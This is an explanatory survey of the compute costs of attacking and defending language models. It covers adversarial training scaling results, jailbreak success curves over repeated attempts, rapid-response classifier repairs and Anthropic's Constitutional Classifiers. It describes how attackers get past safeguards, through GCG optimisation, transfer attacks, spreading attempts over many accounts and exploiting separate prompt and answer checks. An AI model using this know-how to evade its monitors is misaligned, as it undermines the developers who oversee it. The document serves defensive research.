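Antivirus companies pay mostly for analysts and test machines, while malware authors pay for code, access and ways to collect money, so their spending is hard to compare. For attacks on language models, researchers can measure both sides' spending in compute, the number of arithmetic operations computers carry out. An attacker uses compute to search for an input that makes a model fail, and a developer uses it to train the model to withstand such inputs.

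In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the first large public study of this kind. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned most of these into classifiers for six tasks. The tasks were spotting spam (Spam), deciding whether a film review is positive (IMDB), choosing the more helpful of two AI conversations (Helpful), choosing the less harmful of two (Harmless), comparing passwords (PasswordMatch) and comparing word lengths (WordLength).

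The attack success rate in these tests is the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack but gets wrong after it. This includes legitimate emails that the model labels as spam after the attack, so the rate is broader than a miss rate. The main attack, GCG, is strong but requires a lot of compute and full access to the model.

### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that the developer has generated against that same model. Howe and colleagues started from a finished classifier and repeated these steps:

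1. Attack 200 examples from the training data.
2. Add the attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool, favouring recent attacks and those the model handles worst.
4. Return to the first step with a slightly stronger attack.

The clean examples keep the model from forgetting its original task. The largest model went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60, so that the team used similar amounts of compute on each.

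On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Unlike an email provider, a developer who uses this loop doesn't have to wait for real attacks, but can train only on attacks they already know how to run.

### What attackers gain from more compute

Without adversarial training, larger models were often, but not always, harder to attack. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

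Attack compute had a much more regular effect. The results roughly followed this curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a · log(C) + b

p is the attack success rate, C is the compute spent on attacking one input, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of attack compute multiplies the odds of success by 2^a. While success is rare, the success rate also grows as a power law, C^a.

A larger model can slow the attacker's progress by lowering a. The graphs in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* show how much a changed with model size when the team attacked Pythia models that had no adversarial training:

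| Task | Change in a when the model is ten times larger | Variation explained by size |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | 78% |
| Helpful | −0.33 | 80% |
| Harmless | −0.24 | 18% |
| Spam | −0.08 | 9% |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0% |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 2% |

Suppose a is 1.5 for some model on the IMDB task (an invented starting value). Ten times more attack compute would multiply the attack's odds of success by 32. For a model ten times larger, a would be 1.08, and the same increase in compute would multiply the odds by only 12. Increasing model size clearly helped in this way on only two of the six tasks, so a developer can't rely on it.

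*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different curve to jailbreaks, a saturating exponential, in which success rises quickly with attacker compute and then levels off. It also finds that prompting attacks are more efficient than attacks based on numerical optimisation. An attacker who wants to use little compute may therefore never run an optimisation attack like GCG.

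### What defenders gain from more compute

A small amount of adversarial training greatly reduced the success of attacks at first. On Spam, an attack that used 0.0001% of the compute for the model's pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text) succeeded about 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defence in this example used about ten times as much compute as one attack on one input, but the developer only has to train the model once, while attackers have to spend compute on every new input.

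To see how the balance changes as both sides spend more, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. The relation can be written as:

A = c · D^s

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of the line shows how fast attack compute per input must grow with adversarial training compute for the attacker to keep the same success rate. If the slope is 1, the attacker has to double the compute per input each time the defender doubles the compute spent on adversarial training. On Spam, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the compute. The paper plots these slopes without listing their values.

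The exact value of s matters a great deal over several doublings of the developer's compute. Suppose a developer uses about 1,000 times as much compute for adversarial training, which is ten doublings. The attacker would need 256 times as much compute if s were 0.8, but only 32 times as much if s were 0.5 (both values of s are illustrative).

In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, an earlier account of this work, Gleave (2024) wrote that doubling the defender's compute would double the attacker's. The slopes in the published paper are less favourable to the defender. Gleave also wrote that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. This compares training, which is done once, with a single attack, so it makes defence look worse than it is for a widely used model. If training takes 1,000 times as much compute as one attack and attackers make a million attempts, they use 1,000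 times as much compute as the developer in total.

Larger models also tended to take more compute to attack at a given amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters. Gleave adds that a larger model is also more valuable to an attacker, which could cancel some of the benefit to the defender.

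### Fewer examples but more compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round used more compute. Canale (2026) quantified this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using data that Howe and colleagues released to measure how much training it took to reduce GCG's success rate on Spam to 10% in Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

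The number of training examples needed scaled with model size to the power −0.42, and the compute with model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needed about 62% fewer examples but four times as much compute. Pretraining compute grows tenfold for the same increase in size, so the defence's share of total compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

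This is good news for developers of large models, but the exponent of 0.60 is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. Estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49. The smaller models also trained against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have increased the compute they needed and made the estimated exponent too low. The exponents for examples and compute both describe scaling with model size, not coverage.

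### Attacks missing from the training data

Adversarial training against GCG also protected models of every size from a weaker attack. Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against GCG, reducing its success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helping larger models even less. Canale found that no model trained this way reached the 10% target on any of the four tasks. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so how much more of the weak training would be enough is unknown.

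Howe and colleagues then tested two altered versions of GCG on Pythia models trained against the original. Large models kept most of their protection against the milder alteration, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model size was reliably protected against the larger alteration. The team ran that test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but the result matches how deepfake and malware detectors perform on unfamiliar families.

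The slope s was also lower against attacks outside the training data, so the developer gains even less from each doubling of defence compute than the main results suggest. Howe and colleagues did not test combinations of defences, such as a trained model with separate input and output classifiers.

### The compute needed to breach a model

Two attacks can look equally dangerous when compared over a fixed number of attempts, even if one takes far more compute to run. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measured the average compute an attacker needs before half of a set of harmful requests succeed. They ran three attacks on 200 requests, with up to ten steps per request, and repeated each test ten times.

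The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Compute is in trillions of operations, and the percentages are success rates after ten steps.

| Model size | Expensive attack (GCG) | Medium attack | Cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |

The more compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the less intensive one needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model against compute-intensive attacks but does little against those that need less compute.

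Part of this contrast comes from how the team counts compute. GCG runs the target model many times at each step, so its compute would rise about 14-fold even if the larger model were no harder to break. The count for every attack also includes an 8-billion-parameter model that judges each response. By the team's formula, this judge accounts for most of the low-compute attack's total, and the amount it uses doesn't depend on the target's size. The success rates are better evidence for the conclusion, since they fell by 26 percentage points for GCG and by only 5 for the low-compute attack.

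The team needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to run GCG, the most expensive attack, on all 200 requests, and at most an hour for each of the other two. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is 3 to 10 cents per request for GCG and at most 1 cent for the others. These costs would not deter someone who wants a particular answer, but they exclude the attacker's time and apply only to small models.

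An attacker can also save compute by preparing attacks on a small model and using them against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared GCG attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and these worked on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion parameters. Further preparation on the small model stopped helping after the first few steps, which limited what an attacker could gain this way.

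Later training can undo some of a model's protection. The team tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of fine-tuning. The low-compute attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. The later stages taught the model other things as well as safety, and the team thinks those stages gave too little weight to refusals. A developer may therefore have to spend compute on safety training again after improving a model in other ways.

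Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. Extra safety training of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered the medium attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The training used harmful requests in natural language, which look very different from GCG's inputs.

The compute needed to breach the same safety-trained model varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm, with harassment taking the most and cybercrime the least. An attacker pursuing cybercrime therefore needs less compute than the average suggests. The team suspects the training data covered some harms much better than others.

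These tests probably overstate how well the models resist attack, because none of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence. The tests also used an automated judge, which can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones.

### Extra thinking at run time

A developer can also spend compute after training by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's researchers reported in early 2025 that longer reasoning reduced the success of many text attacks, in some cases almost to zero. It helped much less against adversarial images, where the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

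*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. According to this hypothesis, extra run-time compute helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, because a model that can't interpret an attacked input gains little from processing it for longer.

A test of the idea used 200 attacked images and three related models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each model had to pick the correct label from 30 options, first directly and then after reasoning step by step.

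| Adversarial training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 10% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 22% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 29% |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the test is small. McDonald and colleagues treat the first model's gain as not significant because they use a strict threshold of 1%, but the gain would have been significant at the more common 5%. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 percentage points on a harder version of the task, so being larger did not make up for the lack of training on attacks.

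A test with a stronger attack gave clearer results. The team added a defensive instruction to the prompt and repeated it up to five times, which also makes the model process more text. The average number of steps the attacker needed rose from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the untrained one. When the team limited the attack's strength, the lightly trained model's average also rose, from 19 steps to 27.

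Extra reasoning therefore works best as an addition to adversarial training. Adversarial training uses compute once per model, while longer reasoning uses it on every input. In the image test, the models could write up to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) with reasoning and 5 without it. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the developer would have to generate 10,000 longer answers for one chance to stop it. Some of those answers would also be better, since reasoning improved accuracy on ordinary images too.

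### Repeated attempts

Models refuse some requests more reliably than others. Early attempts succeed on the poorly protected requests, and the remaining requests are harder, so later attempts succeed less often on average. The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − m)^n, omits this variation. It gives every attempt the same chance of success, so under the formula the chance of resisting all n attempts falls exponentially with n.

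Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that this can produce two different laws for the chance of resisting k attempts:

- Polynomial: C · k^(−ν)
- Exponential: C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. The polynomial law applies when the model protects some requests almost perfectly. The exponential law applies when every attempt has some minimum chance of success, even on the best-protected request. That minimum is about 1% if μ is 0.01.

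The next table uses invented values, with C = 1, ν = 0.5 and μ = 0.01.

| Attempts | Chance of resisting all, polynomial | Chance of resisting all, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 29% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.00014% |
| 10,000 | 1% | Practically zero |

Under the polynomial law, the chance of resistance falls to 10% after 100 attempts and to 1% after 10,000. Under the exponential law, it falls to 10% after about 43 attempts and to 1% after about 197. A patient attacker is therefore almost certain to succeed under the exponential law, while some requests remain out of reach for a long time under the polynomial law.

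Halder and colleagues found polynomial behaviour when they repeated harmful requests without an added attack. Under a strong attack, a 3-billion-parameter model moved away from that law and its resistance fell much faster. A stronger commercial model stayed close to the law even under attack. This suggests that better safety training can change the shape of the curve as well as lower the success rate of a single attempt, but comparing two models can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

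In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the polynomial law is exact and argues that the apparent switch to an exponential could come from testing a limited number of requests. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and once that is the only one the model still resists, the average chance of resistance falls exponentially, regardless of the earlier trend.

Developers also need to test enough attempts to tell the laws apart. In the invented example, their predictions differ by only three percentage points after 10 attempts, which sampling error could hide. If a developer suspends accounts after 10 blocked requests, a single account poses almost the same risk under either law. But an attacker with 100 accounts could make 1,000 attempts, and the developer's chance of resisting them all would be about one in 30 under one law and about one in 700,000 under the other.

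## Blocking a new jailbreak type after a few examples

A developer can't train a classifier on types of attack that nobody has thought of. It can instead watch for new types and block each one soon after it appears. Email providers fight spam this way, but they learn from a steady stream of user reports, while a developer may have only a handful of examples of a new jailbreak.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a classifier can learn to block a jailbreak strategy from a few examples, or even one. The repair that worked best has four steps:

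1. A review of the model's past answers turns up a jailbreak that worked.
2. A second language model summarises the strategy and writes about 1,000 similar prompts aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Engineers fine-tune the input classifier, which checks each prompt before the main model answers it, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.
4. They reset the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of requests as before.

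Many of the synthetic prompts don't make the intended request. In one published example, a request for bomb-making instructions became a request for help with a community warning signal.

### Results after one example

The team's benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six jailbreak strategies and three target models: GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. The same 8-billion-parameter input classifier protected all three. The team also prepared an altered version of each strategy and kept it out of the training data, to imitate attackers who adapt a jailbreak after defenders block it.

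After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut attack success more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. The 240-fold figure is not very precise because so few attacks still succeeded. The test had about 1,700 attempts on the original strategies, so even if all had worked before fine-tuning, a 240-fold cut would leave only about seven successes, and a few more or fewer would change the factor a lot.

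Fine-tuning was one of five methods in the comparison, all of which used the synthetic prompts:

| Method | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Retrains the input classifier | Best on original and altered strategies |
| Text-matching rules | A model writes rules that match the attacks | Over 15-fold cut on original strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on altered strategies |
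| Examples in the instructions | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on altered strategies than the two methods above |
| Defensive prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's message | Sometimes did better on altered strategies than on original ones |

The fine-tuned classifier also caused the smallest increase in refusals of harmless requests. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of chats, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. Refusals could increase more on other kinds of requests.

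### More synthetic examples or a stronger writer

Without synthetic prompts, the fine-tuned classifier still let through 12% of attacks, averaged over original and altered strategies. With 1,000 attempts at writing new prompts per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. In the runs with fewer synthetic prompts, the team repeated existing prompts to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from more varied prompts rather than a larger training set, as it did for deepfake detectors.

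Using a stronger model to write the prompts helped less than writing more of them. Replacing the weakest writer (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced attack success by about 40%, and some steps up in capability brought no improvement. For the other four methods, the choice of writer hardly mattered. A developer with a limited budget should therefore start by writing more prompts with a mid-sized model.

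### Repairs on newer systems

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier classifier, and split them by date. Training on synthetic variations of the first half cut attack success on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The training also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

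The best evidence from daily use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor updates the small classifier that protects its customers' language models. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless, discard many that the classifier already handles well, and retrain the classifier.

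A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. From April to June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one because the models that write the training data couldn't produce good examples, so staff took over.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it couldn't check their nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Users regained access on July 1. The government's order led to the 19-day suspension, so its length doesn't show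 how long the repair took. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

These cases confirm that developers can quickly block a known jailbreak, including on a current model, but not that one example is enough. Sangfor starts with at least 30 examples, and Anthropic's 2025 test used half of a large collection. For Fable 5, Anthropic gives a figure only for the reported technique, not for altered versions of it.

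### The cost of each new family

With this approach, a developer pays for each family as it appears. The cost per family is roughly:

R + L · (d + t)

R is the cost of the repair, L is the damage per day while the jailbreak works, d is the number of days until the developer notices the jailbreak, and t is the number of days the repair takes.

Sangfor's figures suggest that R can be small. Two hours of staff time at an assumed $100 an hour and six hours on eight graphics processors at $2 per processor per hour cost about $300 in total, excluding the cost of the models that write and check the training data. A large developer would spend more on testing.

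The next table uses invented values: R is $1,000, L is $2,000, detection takes five days and the repair takes one. Each family then costs $13,000, of which $12,000 is damage. The last row assumes that new families appear at random times.

| | 12 new families a year | 120 new families a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Damage before repair | $144,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Total | $156,000 | $1,560,000 |
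| Share of time with at least one jailbreak open | 18% | 86% |

If new families become ten times as common and detection is no faster, the total cost grows tenfold. To keep it at $156,000, the developer would have to notice and repair each jailbreak within about four hours of its first use. If the same attackers use whichever jailbreak is open, the damage might grow only about fivefold, in line with the share of time in the last row.

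Faster repairs alone would barely help. If 120 jailbreak families appeared each year and each took five days to detect, at least one would be open 81% of the time even with instant repairs. Cutting detection to half a day would reduce that to 39%, even if repairs took a day.

In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If such jailbreaks appeared ten times as often and stayed open as long, that limit would rise from 10% to 20% of days to 65% to 89%.

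New threats could also arrive faster than defenders can repair the classifier. Sangfor's manual process handled at most three or four a month, while the automated system could handle 30 or more, even working on one at a time. The system retrains on all the data it has kept, so each new threat adds to the work of later repairs. But each adds fewer than 3,000 items, and the original training set had about 200,000. If every retraining includes that set, the work per repair would double only after about 80 more threats.

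Anthropic says that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack may take weeks or months. A developer with many open reports has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The level can go up if no fix is likely soon.

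False positives can also remain after a repair. In a separate effort, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it to allow more harmless work. Wrongly blocked requests would accumulate if every new jailbreak family added a few, but they don't have to. After six repairs, Sangfor's classifier scored higher than the original on five of six general safety benchmarks and only 0.2 points lower on the sixth.

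### Noticing that a jailbreak has worked

*Rapid Response* assumes that a later review will recognise harmful answers, even if it is too slow to stop them. In the experiment, the model that judged whether an attack had worked also supplied the successful examples, so no success went unnoticed. Real developers have no guarantee that their review will catch every successful attack.

Anthropic looks for jailbreaks by running larger classifiers on past conversations, hiring companies to watch forums and black markets, and paying outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for each universal jailbreak they report. At those prices, finding a jailbreak can cost far more than repairing the classifier.

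Automatic methods are cheaper but miss some attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves any prompt its input check missed but its output check caught. It does not save attacks that get past both checks.

Another approach is to look for unusual prompts. The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks unlike its training data, and typically needed only two small updates to learn a new attack. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six of Sangfor's threats, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of four threats and none of the other two. Those two were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so the prompts didn't look unusual.

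Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct check in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their monitor separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, combines it with other requests known to be harmful, and tests whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and it found some new attacks that their regular classifier had missed. They consider that false-positive rate too high for automatic retraining and suggest using the monitor to flag possible threats for analysts.

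Sangfor's staff confirm every new threat, partly to keep bad examples out of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) warns that generating many training examples from a few observed ones also multiplies the influence of anyone who tampers with those few.

None of these works measures how long attackers use a jailbreak before the developer notices. In the example above, that delay accounts for most of the harm. It is probably short for a jailbreak shared on public forums, but could be much longer for one that a careful attacker keeps private. Anthropic thinks private jailbreaks are unlikely to matter much, because an attacker would have to find one well before everyone hunting for rewards does. That argument is weaker if AI lets a single attacker search as fast as the whole community does.

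### Altered versions and new families

Peng and colleagues chose their altered strategies in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep testing changes against the repaired classifier until one works. They warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may design jailbreaks to get around that response. The 15-fold cut would therefore probably be smaller against a determined attacker.

Ordinary jailbreaks seem to change slowly enough for retraining to keep up. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The team then retrained a classifier every week, using its own predictions as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4% without retraining. It did as well as a classifier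 that received human labels every week. The study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the classifier, and the researchers say the method fails when an attack is completely new.

Sangfor's results show that repairing a classifier against one threat can do little to help it block the next. The company repaired its classifier against six threats in turn, which were three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the classifier hadn't learned to block. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on each threat, where 100 is perfect.

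| Threat, in order of repair | Original classifier | Just before its own repair | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

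The five earlier repairs raised the score on the last technique by about 11 points, and the repair aimed at that technique added 28. The first repair raised the score on territorial misinformation by only three points, and the repair aimed at that threat added 74. The developer therefore still has to notice nearly every new threat and repair the classifier for it. The repairs did last, though. After all six, the score on every threat was within 0.6 points of its value just after repair. The final classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on versions of the three jailbreak techniques that the team had reproduced from published research.

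Known jailbreaks can also stay blocked on leading models, though not every developer achieves this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of more than 60 common jailbreaks, alone and in combination. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to numerous universal jailbreaks.

*DARWIN* (2026) describes continuous adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from an AI attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful items across nine benchmarks. This training could prevent some of the damage that a new jailbreak type does before the developer detects it, but only if the AI attacker finds that type before real attackers do.

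### How long a jailbreak can stay open

Peng and colleagues point out that blocking a jailbreak after its first success doesn't help against attackers who need only one success. They expect rapid repairs to work best when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs access to the model for a long time.

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depend on the second condition. The company assumes a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and acknowledges that it is less sure of its protection if a short exchange is enough.

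*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the acceptable delay for a hypothetical developer who promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. A month is therefore soon enough, and the developer can restrict access to the model if no repair works. The simulation's inputs are only examples, and the argument fails if an attacker can do serious harm within a few days or with a few requests.

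The simulation also has only one jailbreak. If new ones appear often enough, an attacker can move to the next when the developer closes the last. Suppose someone needs 30 days of access in total and quickly learns of every open jailbreak. With 12 new families a year, as in the cost example, getting those 30 days would take about five and a half months. With 120 a year, it would take about five weeks, even though the developer still closes each jailbreak within six days.

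## Jailbreak classifiers in deployment: running costs and hours of attack withstood

Fast repairs shorten the time a jailbreak works, but how often attackers find a new one depends on how hard the classifier is to break. Anthropic tests this difficulty by paying people to attack its classifiers and recording how long they take. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude models against universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published test results for two generations of these classifiers, along with their running costs and how many requests they refuse.

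### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. The training data start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that separates harmful content from harmless content. For example, the model may give recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. Claude wrote a large number of prompts and answers for every category in the rules, harmless as well as harmful.
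2. Anthropic varied these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It added a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, to reduce false positives.
4. It trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers.

Claude wrote each example to fit a rule, so every example came with its label. Anthropic can cover something new by changing the rules and generating the data again.

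The rules describe harmful content, while the known jailbreaks only supply writing styles. A classifier that checks answers may therefore recognise a harmful one even when the jailbreak behind it belongs to a family that isn't in the training data. This doesn't help if the new family also changes what the answer looks like.

### Two tests of the first generation

Anthropic first tested a prototype classifier system by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

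Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% worked without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. Human attackers spent the 3,000 hours on the prototype, so those results don't automatically carry over to the later version.

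### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

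Anthropic paid the challenge's four winners $55,000 in total. It estimates that the 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, which works out at roughly $15 an hour, probably far less than professional testers would charge. All 13,960 people who tried spent more than 10,000 hours between them, so including everyone almost triples the number of hours the system "withstood".

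The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed them.

### Reading prompts and answers together

Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that got past the first-generation classifiers because they judged prompts and answers separately. Both attacks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers can probably find new attacks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

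The first remedy was an "exchange classifier", a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to break but used 50% more compute than the first generation because it ran a larger model over every answer.

To reduce the cost, the team put a cheaper classifier in front. This first stage checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage costs some compute but doesn't affect the user, so the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The average cost of checking an exchange is:

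c₁ + e · c₂

In the team's first version, the first check cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of exchanges went on to the second check. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first check accounts for about 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from making it cheaper.

### A probe of the model's activations

The final version uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe works as follows:

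1. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token.
2. It averages the scores of recent tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't set it off.
3. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

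The probe uses activations that the main model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, the total in the formula falls from 0.43 to 0.055, about an eighth of its earlier value, which agrees with the reduction the team reports. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the first generation. Part of this saving comes from switching to a newer, more efficient model for the larger classifier, which cut its compute by a factor of three.

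Training the probe was harder than running it because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so harmless openings had little influence. Leaving out either this weighting or the averaging let more attacks through.

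One study compared a probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human attackers. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a larger separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked best because they tended to make different mistakes. The recorded attackers were targeting other defences, so a determined attacker would probably get more than 1.4% of attacks past the probe.

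### Running costs and new attack types

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7%. For a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, annual classifier costs would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

The cost of running jailbreak classifiers depends on traffic and the size of the classifiers. A new jailbreak family adds to the training data but doesn't change either one, unless the classifier has to be larger to learn it. So if new families appeared ten times as often, the developer would spend more on finding and repairing jailbreaks, but the cost of running the classifiers might hardly change.

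### Robustness of the four designs

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design during development. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column is the refusal rate on real traffic, converted to refusals per million requests.

| Design | Compute (first generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals per million |
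|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 380 |
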